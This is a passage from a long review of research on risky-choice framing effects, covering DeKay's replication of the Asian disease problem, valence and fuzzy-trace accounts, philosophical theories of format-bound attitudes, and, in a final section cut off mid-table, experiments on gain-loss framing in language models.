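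*Explaining Risky Choices with Judgments* (2021), by Reyna, Brainerd and two colleagues, reports that the effects of deletion found in forced choices also appear when people rate how attractive each option is. An option's rating depended partly on whether the other option's description included a zero outcome. If people have a format-bound attitude here, the format must include the other option as well as the wording of the one being rated.

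### Scoring what each description mentions

A simpler theory can explain these results without the contrast between some and none. In *When Does Framing Influence Preferences, Risk Perceptions, and Risk Attitudes*, Tombu and Mandel (2015) proposed the explicated valence account, in which people respond to the good and bad aspects that a description states outright. A description is positive if it mentions only the good aspect, negative if it mentions only the bad aspect, and mixed if it mentions both. On this account, people prefer positive descriptions to mixed ones, and mixed ones to negative ones.

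In the gain frame of the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" is positive and the gamble is mixed, so people take the sure option. In the loss frame, "400 people will die" is negative and the gamble is still mixed, so they gamble. If the gamble's zero part is missing, both options are positive in the gain frame and both are negative in the loss frame, so people have no reason to prefer one over the other. If the sure option is described completely, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", both options are mixed and the framing effect should disappear.

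DeKay and Dou turned this account into numbers. They gave a description a score of +1 if it mentions only the good aspect, −1 if it mentions only the bad aspect, and 0 if it mentions both. The attraction of the gamble is then its own score minus that of the sure option:

attraction of gamble = score of gamble − score of sure option

For the standard wording, the attraction is −1 in the gain frame and +1 in the loss frame. The predicted framing effect is half the difference, or 1. Removing the nonzero part gives −2 and +2, so the predicted effect doubles. Tombu and Mandel's ranking of descriptions does not obviously imply this doubling, because it does not specify whether people prefer a positive description more strongly over a negative one than over a mixed one.

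On the lower-bound reading, "200 will be saved" means "at least 200", so mentioning only the good aspect raises an option's average outcome, and mentioning only the bad aspect lowers it. DeKay points out that the simplest version of this account makes exactly the same predictions as the valence scores. The valence explanation is that people respond to how good a description sounds, whereas on the lower-bound reading they think it describes a better outcome. A good fit to the scores therefore can't show which explanation is right.

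In 1991, Reyna and Brainerd tested an idea close to the valence account, the "halo" hypothesis that people given one positive and one negative option simply pick the positive one. They rejected it and concluded that people instead convert the problem into positive terms to avoid thinking about negations. But DeKay's figures for problems of this kind look much like a halo effect. People chose the gamble 62% of the time when the sure option mentioned only the people not saved and the gamble mentioned only the chance of saving everyone. They chose it 21% of the time when the sure option mentioned only those who would not die and the gamble mentioned only the chance that everyone would.

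### Eighteen ways to describe the same choice

The standard experiment changes both the wording, from "saved" to "die", and the aspect of the sure option that is mentioned, from the 200 people who live to the 400 who die. DeKay and Dou call such comparisons mismatched. A matched comparison mentions the same aspects in both frames, such as "200 people will be saved" and "200 people will not die". If people respond only to which aspects a description mentions, the frame should make no difference in a matched comparison.

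The sure option can be described by its good aspect, its bad aspect or both, and so can the gamble. That gives nine pairs of descriptions in each frame, and so 81 ways to compare a gain frame with a loss frame. Almost all earlier work used only a few of them. Dou and DeKay (2019) noted in *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options* that the review in which Broniatowski and Reyna's model did so well includes results for seven of the 81.

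DeKay and Dou tested all 18 pairs with 906 people online and 521 undergraduates. The valence scores predicted the choices well, and so did two versions of fuzzy-trace theory. But some framing effect remained after they controlled for the content of the descriptions, whichever theory they used. An effect appeared even when both options had complete descriptions, which they had not expected from earlier studies. However, only 97 people saw complete descriptions, and the sure option always came first, which can make framing effects larger.

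DeKay designed the 2026 replication to address these weaknesses. Each of the 1,697 US adults saw one of the 18 pairs of descriptions in four scenarios, always in the same frame. The scenarios involved a disease threatening 3,000 people, a drought threatening 24,000 acres of crops, an investment of $15,000 and a wildfire threatening 7,200 animals. The gamble's chance of success ranged from one in four to one in two, and DeKay randomised which option came first. He assigned many more people to the complete descriptions than to the others to get a precise estimate for them, and 477 of them remained after exclusions. The sample had only about half as many people with no education beyond high school as it should have had.

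The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the gamble, pooled over the four scenarios. The last column covers the standard versions of the gist account, the valence scores and the lower-bound reading, which agree on these four comparisons.

| Wording | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap in points | Prospect theory | Gist, valence and lower-bound accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% | 24 | Effect | Effect |
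| Zero parts removed | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7 | Same effect as standard | No effect |
| Nonzero parts removed | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71 | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Complete descriptions | 25.0% | 34.9% | 10 | No clear prediction | No effect |

When the zero parts were missing, the gap was slightly reversed. With about 125 people behind these two figures, a difference of seven points could easily be chance, but a gap as large as the standard one would be hard to miss. The result counts against prospect theory, at least if people do not fill in the missing part. Both shares are also well below the 55% that the formal version of fuzzy-trace theory predicts with its earlier parameters. They can still fit the theory if these participants disliked risk more, but in this sample people without a contrast to guide them were not just choosing at random.

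Removing the nonzero parts had by far the largest effect. The same kind of programme attracted 11% of choices when people read only that it might save nobody, and 82% when they read only that possibly nobody would die. All the theories predict a larger gap here, so its size does little to distinguish them. The gap is also weak evidence of inconsistency, because neither group has enough information to know that the other faces the same choice.

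Other comparisons reverse the effect. If the sure option mentions only a negation, such as "400 people will not be saved" or "200 people will not die", and the gamble mentions both aspects, 35% choose the gamble in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. If the gamble instead mentions only the opposite aspect, as in the halo problems, the reversed gap is 41 points. An experimenter can therefore move the gap anywhere from 71 points in the usual direction to 41 points in the opposite direction by choosing what to mention.

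These swings follow the scores closely. In DeKay's statistical model, each extra point of attraction multiplied the odds of choosing the gamble by about 2.4. The pattern across the 18 pairs was nearly the same as in 2024, correlating 0.95 with the earlier online sample and 0.92 with the students. The scores predicted choices in all four scenarios, whichever option came first. So choices depend on the description in a regular, repeatable way.

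But the frame also mattered. Among people who saw descriptions with the same score, the odds of choosing the gamble were about 2.2 times as high in the loss frame as in the gain frame. Over the whole experiment, people chose the gamble 31% of the time in the gain frame and 42% of the time in the loss frame. This gap of 11 to 12 percentage points is about half the standard framing effect, and it remains even though the design gives both frames the same mixture of aspects. DeKay found a statistically significant effect in seven of the nine matched comparisons.

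### The effect with complete descriptions

The comparison between complete descriptions is the cleanest test of description invariance. People in both frames read what happens to everyone under both programmes, so they have nothing to fill in and little reason to read a number as a minimum. The frames differ only in that one uses "saved" and "not saved" and the other uses "do not die" and "die". The share choosing the gamble was still about 10 percentage points higher in the loss frame, a little over two-fifths the size of the standard effect. The difference was significant in three of the four scenarios and whichever option came first.

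Many earlier studies had found no framing effect with complete descriptions. DeKay mentions that most were done in other countries and without online samples, and that some used unusual procedures, including one with videos of balls rolling down tracks. But they may simply have been too small, since they typically had fewer than 100 people for complete descriptions. With 50 people in each frame making one choice each, the standard error of the gap would be about nine percentage points, so most studies of that size would miss a real effect of 10 points.

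For prospect theory, this result mainly counts against the idea that people add the value of the lives saved to the value of the lives lost. Adding them would favour the gamble in both frames, but people chose the sure option 75% of the time in the gain frame and 65% of the time in the loss frame. A smaller framing effect of the right kind could arise if people paid more attention to gains in one frame and to losses in the other, but the theory does not determine how much attention each number gets.

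The lower-bound reading can't explain the effect, because that reading depends on a description leaving something out. DeKay found another problem with it. The gamble's description affected choices nearly twice as much as the sure option's did. If the lower-bound reading produced the effect, the sure option's description should matter more, because Mandel had found that people are more likely to read an incomplete sure option as a minimum than an incomplete gamble.

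Fuzzy-trace theory gives no clear prediction for some of the 18 pairs, because it does not specify how people compare "some people will not be saved" with "no people will be saved". DeKay tried three possibilities. He derived the first from Broniatowski and Reyna's statements about how the categories fit together, which oddly imply that saving none is better than some not being saved. In the second, people have no preference between the two. In the third, which DeKay added for the replication, people prefer some not being saved to none being saved. Kühberger and Tanner had thought this preference obvious, since the outcome in which only some go unsaved "certainly can't be worse".

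The third version fitted best of the three and predicted a framing effect in four of the nine matched comparisons, but it still predicted none for complete descriptions. A complete description gives both a good and a bad aspect of each option, and the categorical comparisons that favour the sure option cancel those that favour the gamble. Explaining why the frame still matters requires some categorical comparisons to count for more than others, and a scheme with only "some" and "none" has no natural way to represent that difference.

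### Making negations milder

DeKay's solution was to change the valence scores so that a negation counts for less. The standard scores treat "400 people will not be saved" as exactly as bad as "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" as exactly as good as "no people will die". In the new model, the negations in the sure option are milder than the zero outcomes in the gamble. A single number, *f*, controls how much milder:

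new score of sure option = f × old score + (1 − f) in the gain frame

new score of sure option = f × old score − (1 − f) in the loss frame

If *f* is 1, nothing changes. DeKay estimated it at 0.61, which gives these scores:

| Sure option mentions | Old score | New score, gain frame | New score, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good aspect only | +1 | +1 ("200 are saved") | +0.23 ("200 do not die") |
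| Both aspects | 0 | +0.39 | −0.39 |
| Bad aspect only | −1 | −0.23 ("400 are not saved") | −1 ("400 die") |

The gamble keeps its old scores because its description contains no negations of this kind, so with complete descriptions it scores 0. Its attraction is therefore 0 − 0.39 = −0.39 in the gain frame and 0 − (−0.39) = +0.39 in the loss frame, and the predicted framing effect is 0.39. The prediction for the standard wording is still 1. The effect for complete descriptions should be about two-fifths as large as the standard effect, which is close to the observed effects of 10 points and 24 points. The model still predicts no effect without the zero parts and a doubled effect without the nonzero parts, because those comparisons involve no negations.

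The model also predicts reversed effects better than the old scores do. The old scores imply that the strongest reversal, with negations in the sure option, should be as large as the enlarged effect found without the nonzero parts. In the units of DeKay's statistical model, the reversal measured 2.96 and the enlarged effect 4.84, a ratio of 0.61, exactly as the new scores imply. The same choices helped to determine *f*, so this match is less impressive than it looks, but a model in which negations count fully gets the ratio badly wrong.

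With the new scores, the remaining effect of the frame was small and no longer significant. Among models without a separate term for the frame, the model using these scores also did best on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. It scored 7,527, compared with 7,581 for the best version of fuzzy-trace theory (lower is better).

However, DeKay did not preregister the model before collecting the data. He added it knowing that an unexplained effect of the frame remained, and chose a form that would let *f* account for it. A researcher with that freedom can often find a formula that fits.

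The model does more than rename the leftover effect, for two reasons. First, when DeKay applied the value of *f* from the replication to the 2024 data, the frame's separate effect disappeared in both of those samples, and the model did better than every version of fuzzy-trace theory and the other valence models. He already had the older data, so this is weaker evidence than a new prediction, but he did not adjust *f* to fit them. Second, the model links two facts that could have been unrelated. If negations in the sure option are mild, the sure option's description should affect choices less than the gamble's, and the frame should matter even in matched comparisons. In a model that estimated these effects separately, the difference in influence between the two descriptions implies a frame effect of about 1.06 in the model's units. The observed effect was somewhat smaller, at 0.77, but of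 the same order.

DeKay inferred from people's choices that they find negations milder, so we still need direct evidence. He recommends collecting ratings of the descriptions and their parts. The word "not" might make a description milder, or the numbers might. Leaving 400 people unsaved is less bad than saving nobody out of 600, so the intuition behind the model could come from arithmetic alone. But the model also gives "400 people die" the same score as "600 people die", even though the numbers differ. Ratings of sentences that vary the number and the negation separately could show which explanation is right.

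If the model is right, people's responses depend on how strongly a description expresses something good or bad, as well as on its category. DeKay suggests that fuzzy-trace theory and the valence account could both become less categorical, and says that Reyna has since extended fuzzy-trace theory with a similar ordering of negations and zero outcomes. Fuzzy-trace theory's main idea, that people choose by a simplified meaning, could survive this change, but the purely categorical version does not explain the effect with complete descriptions.

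### Groups and individuals

DeKay warns that differences between groups may not hold for individuals. Each participant saw only one of the 18 pairs of descriptions, so the experiment can't show how any one person would respond to another pair.

The group figures do limit how many choices could switch between frames, assuming people would answer each version as they would have answered it alone. With the nonzero parts missing, at least 71% of choices would depend on the description, switching from the sure option to the gamble when the frame changes. With complete descriptions, between 10% and 35% would switch in that direction, so at least 65% would not show the usual framing effect.

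The limits don't show how an individual evaluates a description, and the case against categorical gist is weaker for individuals than for groups. Suppose that 61% of people respond only to the aspects a description mentions, as the old scores assume. The other 39% convert negations, so that "400 will not be saved" becomes "200 will be saved" and "200 will not die" becomes "400 will die". They treat every description of the sure option as good in the gain frame and bad in the loss frame. The average score of "400 will not be saved" is then 0.61 × (−1) + 0.39 × (+1), or about −0.22, and a complete description in the gain frame averages +0.39. These scores match DeKay's apart from rounding, even though nobody in this group finds a negation mild. Everyone uses simple categories, and some people apply the kind of conversion that Reyna and Brainerd described in 1991.

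If some people in a group convert negations and others don't, the graded scores would not describe anyone's attitude. With complete descriptions, those who convert negations would show a framing effect, and the rest would have no preference between the options. To distinguish this group from one in which everyone finds negations somewhat milder, researchers would have to give the same people several kinds of description and check whether their answers fall into two distinct patterns.

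## When predictable sensitivity amounts to an attitude

DeKay could predict many of his participants' choices from the descriptions they had read, and the pattern held across samples and scenarios. This regularity isn't enough to show that the choices express a real attitude, because some things respond systematically without having attitudes at all.

### What a regular error reveals

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, most people see a line with inward-pointing arrowheads at its ends as longer than an equally long line with outward-pointing ones. If they were guessing, their errors would go both ways. Because the errors mostly go one way, we can infer that the visual system takes account of the ends of a line when it estimates length. Framing effects support a similar inference. The direction and size of the shifts in DeKay's experiment show that people represent an option partly by what its description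 mentions.

The illusion also shows the limit of this inference. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer but believes they are equal, and would cut two pieces of string to the same length to cover them. The regular error reveals how the lines look to that person, not what the person believes. A framing effect could likewise show how two programmes strike people without showing what they think of them.

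Other regular responses involve no attitude, or at least not the one they suggest. A thermostat set to 19 degrees turns the heating on whenever the air around it is colder than that. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but few people would say that it cares whether anyone is warm. Similarly, a person who always picks the first option on a list would choose the sure option in both frames of the original disease problem, because it comes first, and would seem to have a settled dislike of gambling with lives. Reversing the order of the options would reverse this person's answers, so giving the same answer in both frames does not prove an attitude either.

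### Four conditions

An attitude also requires something that the thermostat and the list habit lack. Both are already stable, since they will respond the same way next week. We should still require stability, because it rules out passing moods and the effects of the previous question. A format-bound attitude needs to be stable only within its format.

An attitude should also transfer to new problems, but transfer is evidence of an attitude only if it follows the attitude's subject matter. Someone who cares about saving lives should show it in problems about floods and fires as well as disease, including ones they have never seen. The thermostat fails this test because it responds only to the temperature at its own sensor. The list habit fails because it transfers too widely, affecting choices of soup and political candidates as much as rescue programmes.

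Attitudes also influence action, not only answers to hypothetical questions. People can learn to repeat that safety comes first and still drive without a seat belt. The thermostat acts on its surroundings in only one way. A person who wants to be warm might turn on the heating, close a window or put on a jumper, depending on what they believe will work.

That flexibility depends on the last condition, interaction with other beliefs and goals. Suppose a farmer reads that 200 out of 600 locusts "will be saved" under one pest-control programme, while another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. If the word "saved" triggers a preference for the sure option, the farmer will choose that option. If the farmer is judging the options by whether they get rid of the locusts, the gamble should look better, because it might leave none alive. When the same outcomes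 are described by how many locusts will "die", the sure option should look better to that farmer. So the usual framing effect should reverse when people want the opposite outcome.

Economic games provide some evidence of interaction. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other declines, neither gets anything. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to decline an offer when the option was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff". The researchers traced the difference to people's views of which action was morally right. A response that depends on moral beliefs is unlike a thermostat's, although players may also have inferred from the label which norms applied.

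These conditions come in degrees, and an attitude can partly fail one of them and still be an attitude. Someone can form a firm preference this morning and lose it tomorrow, or care about something they never get a chance to act on. None of the conditions requires a brain, so we can apply them to language models too.

### How theories of belief weigh the conditions

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a belief or preference, and this affects which conditions matter most.

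Dispositional theories, such as Eric Schwitzgebel's, hold that having an attitude means being disposed to act, speak and feel in the ways typical of it. It therefore matters a lot whether a response transfers to other situations and influences action. A person with only some of the typical dispositions is an in-between case. Someone who favours the sure option when outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths, has some of the dispositions typical of preferring each programme. A dispositionalist can therefore say of either programme that neither "prefers it" nor "does not prefer it" is quite right.

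According to representational theories, which Jerry Fodor defended, having an attitude requires a mental representation with the right content that plays the right part in a person's thinking. Behaviour is only evidence of the attitude, since two people could make identical choices, one because of a stored value and the other out of habit. Format-dependence is unsurprising on this view, because a stored representation has to have some format. Stability and interaction matter because they help to show that something is stored and that other thoughts can use it.

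Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think that we have the attitudes that the best overall interpretation of our behaviour attributes to us. For them, interaction matters most, because interpreting someone involves finding beliefs and goals that make sense together. Dennett was willing to attribute a few very simple beliefs even to a thermostat, though this adds little to an explanation of how it works. In the disease problem, it is hard to interpret someone who switches as having one preference between the programmes. But both choices make sense if we suppose that the person wants people to live and thinks about this differently in the two frames.

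On all three theories, therefore, a person who switches can have a real attitude of some kind. The theories differ most over a person who meets the behavioural conditions by following a rule. Most dispositionalists would say this person has the attitude, but a representationalist who thinks the value itself must be stored would not.

### Questions that cue gist or detail

Research on health provides the best human evidence that attitudes tied to a format influence action. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether people who take more risks see more or less danger in what they do. In *Explaining Contradictory Relations Between Risk Perception and Risk Taking* (2007; full article 2008), Mills, Reyna and Estrada proposed that the answer depends on the kind of memory a question brings to mind. They asked 596 adolescents in several ways about the risks of behaviour such as unprotected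 sex.

Adolescents who took more risks reported higher risk when asked for specific details or quantities, but lower risk when asked for an overall judgement. Fuzzy-trace theory explains both results. A specific question brings to mind what a teenager has done, so the answer reflects past behaviour. A global question retrieves the gist, such as "sex is risky", which may have kept the teenager from taking risks.

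Simple principles were the most strongly associated with less risk-taking. Young adolescents who applied the principle "no risk is better than some risk" to starting to have sex were about half as likely to have done so as those who applied "less risk is better than more." The two principles mean nearly the same thing, but the first distinguishes no risk from some risk, while the second compares amounts.

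However, the opposite correlations don't require two conflicting attitudes. A teenager who has unprotected sex is more likely to get an infection than one who does not, so a higher answer to a specific question about personal chances may be accurate. The same teenager can think, without contradiction, that sex is not very dangerous in general and that their own risk is above average. Having sex may also lead teenagers to give up the stricter principle, instead of the principle keeping them from having sex.

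Brust-Renck, Reyna and colleagues (2014), in *A Fuzzy-Trace Theory Account of Contradictory Relations Between Risk Perception and Risk-Taking*, reported a similar reversal for flu vaccination among 826 people. Those who reported higher risk on the specific and quantitative questions were less likely to have had the vaccine in the past year or to intend to get it, while those who reported higher risk on the gist questions were more likely to have had it or to intend to get it. Agreement with simple values, such as that it is better to get the vaccine than to risk getting the flu, was most strongly related to vaccination.

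Brust-Renck and colleagues concluded that changing the retrieval cues alone had reversed the correlation. But the two sets of questions covered different risks. The detailed set included the dangers of the vaccine, while the gist set included the danger of flu and the benefits of the vaccine. People who fear a vaccine tend to avoid it, and people who fear flu tend to want protection, whatever the format of the question. A clean test would compare global and detailed questions about the same danger.

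Reyna, Edelson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, came closer by asking 722 young adults and 185 members of the wider community about the risks of the flu vaccine both ways. Participants rated the overall risks as none, low, medium or high for the gist question, and gave the chances of 11 specific harms from 0% to 100% for the quantitative version. The table shows how strongly answers to the gist questions correlated with intentions to get vaccinated.

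| What participants rated | Young adults | Community members |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with simple values, such as not giving other people the flu | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Overall benefits of the vaccine | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Agreement that feeling fine makes the vaccine unnecessary | −0.57 | −0.75 |
| Overall risks of the vaccine | −0.23 | −0.45 |

Demographics, access to the vaccine and knowledge of the facts explained 14% of the variation in the young adults' intentions. Adding the gist and quantitative questions raised this to 58%, and leaving out the quantitative ones made little difference. For vaccination in the past year, the figure rose from 5% to 32%. Among community members, it rose from 57% to 80% for intentions and from 42% to 58% for vaccination in the past year. Numeracy and cognitive reflection scores, available only for the community members, did not correlate with intentions or behaviour.

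The study did not reproduce the clean reversal. Young adults who gave higher percentages for the vaccine's harms had weaker intentions to get it, as did those who rated its overall risks higher. Higher percentages went with slightly stronger intentions only after Reyna and colleagues controlled for the other answers, and a change of sign like this can occur simply because the questions overlap. In the community sample, the percentages had no significant relation to intentions after the other answers were controlled for.

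The belief that vaccination is unnecessary when you feel fine is more useful evidence of transfer. Reyna and colleagues derived it from the usual choice between a sure gain and a gamble. Staying unvaccinated means feeling okay, while getting the vaccine means feeling okay or perhaps not, so a simple contrast favours doing nothing. Reyna applies the same analysis to a teenager choosing between seeing friends under adult supervision and going to a bigger party with alcohol and drugs. A teenager who weighs the details may well prefer the party, because the rewards are larger and trouble is unlikely. One who thinks in terms of gist would compare having fun with either having fun or getting into trouble, and avoid the party. An attitude should show this kind of transfer, although the vaccination study could not show whether people who think this way about vaccines also show framing effects.

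The link with action is weaker than these figures suggest. People reported whether they had been vaccinated before answering any other questions, so the wish to justify what they had just reported may have shaped their values. Some value questions were about a duty to protect others by getting vaccinated, which is close to an intention to do it. The two global ratings were also less informative about actual vaccination. Among young adults, 78% of those who had been vaccinated rated the vaccine's benefits as medium or high and its risks as low or none, but so did 52% of those who had not.

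Randomised experiments can give better evidence about causes, and Reyna and colleagues cite earlier work on changing people's gist to support a causal interpretation. Reyna and Mills ran one such experiment, reported in *Theoretically motivated interventions for reducing sexual risk taking in adolescence*, with 734 adolescents in Arizona, Texas and New York. They used the theory to improve a programme for preventing pregnancy and sexually transmitted infections. But a programme with several components can also change knowledge and motivation, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of gist.

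The influenza study also provides little evidence about stability. The 11 questions about values formed a very reliable scale (0.91 among young adults and 0.96 in the community sample, where 1 is the maximum), but this kind of reliability only means that people answered similar questions alike in one session. Reyna and colleagues argue that people must have stored the gist of the benefits and risks, because a few seconds isn't long enough to list and weigh them all, but people could also construct a rough impression in that time. Reyna and colleagues themselves suggest that people may form an intention to get vaccinated only when a researcher asks about it.

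### Belief limited by topic and memory

Two formal models suggest that attitudes can depend on descriptions and still fit into an orderly account of the mind. We might question this even if we had better evidence that such attitudes are stable.

Berto and Özgün (2023), in *The Logic of Framing Effects*, begin with physicians who believe that patients should have an operation with a 90% survival rate but do not believe that they should have one with a 10% mortality rate. The physicians understand both descriptions, unlike William III, who could not have had beliefs about avoiding nuclear war because he had no idea what a nuclear weapon was. Berto and Özgün suggest that the physicians do not think about mortality while they are thinking about survival.

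In the model, a person has a finite number of memories. Each memory has an informational content, which is the set of possible situations it leaves open, and a topic. Only one memory is active at a time, meaning that it is in working memory and available for reasoning. The person actively believes a sentence if it meets two requirements:

1. The sentence is true in every situation that the active memory leaves open.
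2. The topic of the sentence is part of the topic of the active memory.

Suppose a person's active memory is about survival and leaves open only situations in which 90% of patients survive. "The survival rate is 90%" meets both requirements. "The mortality rate is 10%" is true in the same situations, but it has a different topic, so the person does not actively believe it.

Passive belief works the same way, except that it uses all the person's memories together. The sentence must be true in every situation compatible with all of them, and its topic must be part of their combined topic. A physician who has the concept of mortality therefore passively believes that the mortality rate is 10%, and may passively believe that the two rates are equivalent, but uses neither belief while thinking only about survival.

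The model is orderly because many inferences still hold. Anyone who actively believes that John is tall and handsome also actively believes that he is tall. A person who actively believes one sentence also actively believes any sentence that follows from it, provided that the topic of the second sentence is in working memory. No one can actively believe both a sentence and its negation. The model drops only the assumption that people believe everything equivalent to, or implied by, what they believe.

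This model fits some features of the disease problem but not others. Berto and Özgün hold that "not" adds nothing to a sentence's topic. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will not be saved" both seem to be about how many people are saved, so someone who understands the problem and actively believes one should actively believe the other. But in DeKay's experiment, replacing one with the other changed people's choices a lot. The model fits the smaller effect better, the one that remained when the descriptions were complete and one frame was about being saved and the other about dying.

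A harder problem is that the model explains why people may lack a belief in one frame, but not why they have the opposite belief. Most people in the loss frame of the original experiment chose the gamble, so they did more than stop preferring the sure option. If we add a memory about saving that supports "the sure option is better" and another about dying that supports "the gamble is better", no situation is compatible with both. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the remaining situations, because there are none, so the person would passively believe everything on any topic they understand. We could avoid this by defining passive belief as what at least one memory supports, instead of what all of them support together. A person could then passively believe two things without passively believing their conjunction, which seems right for people whose memories conflict.

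### Utilities for descriptions

Berto and Özgün's model covers belief but not choice. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern 2021) deals with choice. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of decision, an action is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Bjorndahl and Halpern instead represent an action by a description of what it brings about. For example, raising the minimum wage to $15 becomes do(minimum wage = $15), and leaving it alone becomes do(true), since "true" is already the case.

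Descriptions leave things out. The one about the minimum wage does not specify whether businesses will close or jobs will disappear. In the model, a selection function fills in the missing details by choosing, for each starting state, one state in which the description is true. We can think of this as the closest such state from the person's point of view. The person then prefers the action with the higher expected utility:

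expected utility = sum over states of (probability of the state × utility of the state the action leads to)

Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if someone's preferences between described actions obey certain rules, we can construct states, probabilities, utilities and a selection function so that the person's choices maximise expected utility. We don't need to know any of these in advance. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the result from single actions to sequences.

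For the disease problem, let the utility be 1 if everyone lives and 0 if everyone dies. The gamble is then worth 1/3 in both frames. The usual framing effect requires the sure option to be worth more than 1/3 when the description is "200 people will be saved" and less than 1/3 when it is "400 people will die". Its value can differ in this way if people fill in the missing details differently in each frame, for instance by adopting the lower-bound reading, on which some of the other 400 may survive. But if people choose the closest state that fits a description, and exactly the same states fit both descriptions, they must choose the same state in both frames. So the model allows a framing effect only if, in the person's own picture of the possibilities, different states fit two descriptions that an outsider regards as equivalent.

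Experiments with games provide a reason to let utility depend on wording even when people know all the outcomes. Capraro and colleagues describe a choice between an equal division of money among three people and an unequal division with a larger total. More people chose the larger total when researchers called it "more generous", and more chose the equal division when they called it "more fair". A utility function that depends only on how much each person receives cannot explain this, but one that assigns value to acting fairly or generously can, and people could apply it consistently.

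Utilities for descriptions could fit any choices, since we could give "saved" and "not die" whatever values match what people choose. Bjorndahl and Halpern limit this freedom by requiring that preferences be transitive and that a result two actions share under some condition not affect the choice between them. People who give the usual answers to the Allais paradox violate the second requirement when the options are set out as conditional actions. The theorem therefore proves that choices influenced by wording can be as orderly as expected utility requires, but we need experiments to find out how many people choose that way.

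### Several stable intuitions

Joshua Knobe thinks the apparent instability in framing effects may be a conflict between stable judgements. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025), he recalls that psychologists used to group framing effects with social priming, in which a hot drink or a dirty desk supposedly changed people's moral judgements. Both seemed to show that trivial influences easily change our judgements. But many of the best-known priming results failed to replicate, while framing effects did replicate, so Knobe thinks framing needs a different explanation.

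His alternative comes from the way philosophical problems arise. In the problem of moral luck, it seems that a careless driver who hurts no one deserves little blame, that an equally careless driver who kills someone deserves a lot, and that luck alone cannot make a difference to blame. These intuitions conflict, but each of them can be perfectly stable. Knobe reports three similar intuitions about the disease problem:

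1. In the gain frame, the sure option is the right choice.
2. In the loss frame, the gamble is the right choice.
3. The right choice cannot differ between the two frames.

He has all three at once and, like Tversky and Kahneman, compares this to a visual illusion. In reply to a comment, he says the important question is whether people can feel the conflict at a single moment or whether each frame puts them into a way of thinking that temporarily hides the other.

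If people can feel the conflict, topic and memory cannot be the whole explanation, because people are then considering both judgements at once. This does not strictly contradict Berto and Özgün's rule that active beliefs are consistent, since an intuition need not be a belief. We can have the intuition that one line is longer than another while believing that they are equal. For the same reason, stable intuitions alone do not establish stable attitudes. For example, someone who finds the gamble attractive in the loss frame but always overrules that intuition does not prefer the gamble.

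The failure of social priming is indirect evidence at best, because preferences could be too stable for a dirty desk to affect and still depend on the order in which people consider the options. Knobe's reaction is only one case, and many of Frisch's participants did not share his third intuition, since they saw nothing wrong with treating the two versions differently. Researchers could test the proposal by asking the same people about each frame several times over some months, then showing them both frames together. If Knobe is right, each judgement should stay the same over time, and people who see both frames should feel conflicted without losing either judgement.

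### A lasting value without a lasting preference

Even if people do have such stable reactions, we still need to know what the underlying attitude is about. People can hold both of fuzzy-trace theory's values, the one about saving and the one about dying, whichever frame they read. But the two values favour different programmes, so a person would also need a settled way of deciding which value matters more to have a lasting preference between the programmes.

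The evidence for the values is much better than the evidence for such a ranking. The values apply to many situations, and in the vaccination research similar simple principles were related to what people did. The values would also combine sensibly with other goals if the farmer's choices reversed as expected. People who switch with the frame show no sign of a fixed ranking. If the wording determines which value they apply, they may have no preference between the programmes until they read a description of them. People who give the same answer in both frames may have a ranking, but they may also be following a habit or trying to look consistent.

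Someone who thinks that people construct their preferences can accept all of this. Fischhoff's position allowed for a few basic values from which people derive most of their answers. On that view, the value about saving lives existed before the experiment and the preference for the sure option did not, so calling the preference a format-bound attitude confuses it with the value from which it was derived. Chater would also deny that people have stored values, but the constructive view does not require this.

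A defender of format-bound attitudes can reply that someone who reliably derives the same preference from the same wording has a lasting preference for the sure option as described in terms of saving. The constructivist can reasonably answer that reliable responses to the disease problem could reflect a disposition to form a preference rather than a preference already held. Similarly, most adults would reliably say that 37 times 3 is 111, but few of them believed it before working it out. Until then, they were disposed to form the belief but did not yet hold it.

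The comparison with arithmetic also suggests that we can tell what was there beforehand by checking whether it depends on the order of the steps. The answer is the same whether you multiply the 30 or the 7 first, but the meta-analysis of query theory found that changing the order in which people consider their reasons substantially reduces the effect of the frame on choice. At least part of the preference therefore depends on how people reach it. Changing the order probably wouldn't persuade anyone that saving no one is better than saving some.

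## How language models respond to gain and loss wording

Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, are convenient subjects for framing experiments. A person who has answered one version of the disease problem may remember it when answering the other. A model keeps no record of earlier conversations unless someone supplies it, so researchers can give it both versions many times and get a separate answer each time. They can then check whether its answers differ more between the two wordings than between repetitions of the same wording.

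In most gain-loss experiments, language models' answers change with the wording, usually in the same direction as people's answers. The size of the effect varies a great deal between models and prompts, and a few experiments have found no effect or a reversed one.

### Choosing between a sure option and a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios modelled on the disease problem. An outbreak threatens 600 people, a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment, a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest, and an organisation may lose a reserve fund of $600,000. In each, the sure option saves a third of what is at risk, and the gamble saves all or none of it.

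The original versions worded the outbreak and fund scenarios as gains and the storm and wildfire scenarios as losses, so a model that was simply more cautious with people and money would have seemed to show a framing effect. To rule this out, Chandramouli and Gernand wrote a mirrored version of each scenario in the opposite frame. Each model answered every version 30 times, with the two options in random order. The table shows how often each model took the sure option, out of 120 answers in each frame.

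| Model | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap in points | Most that repeated answers could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 18% |
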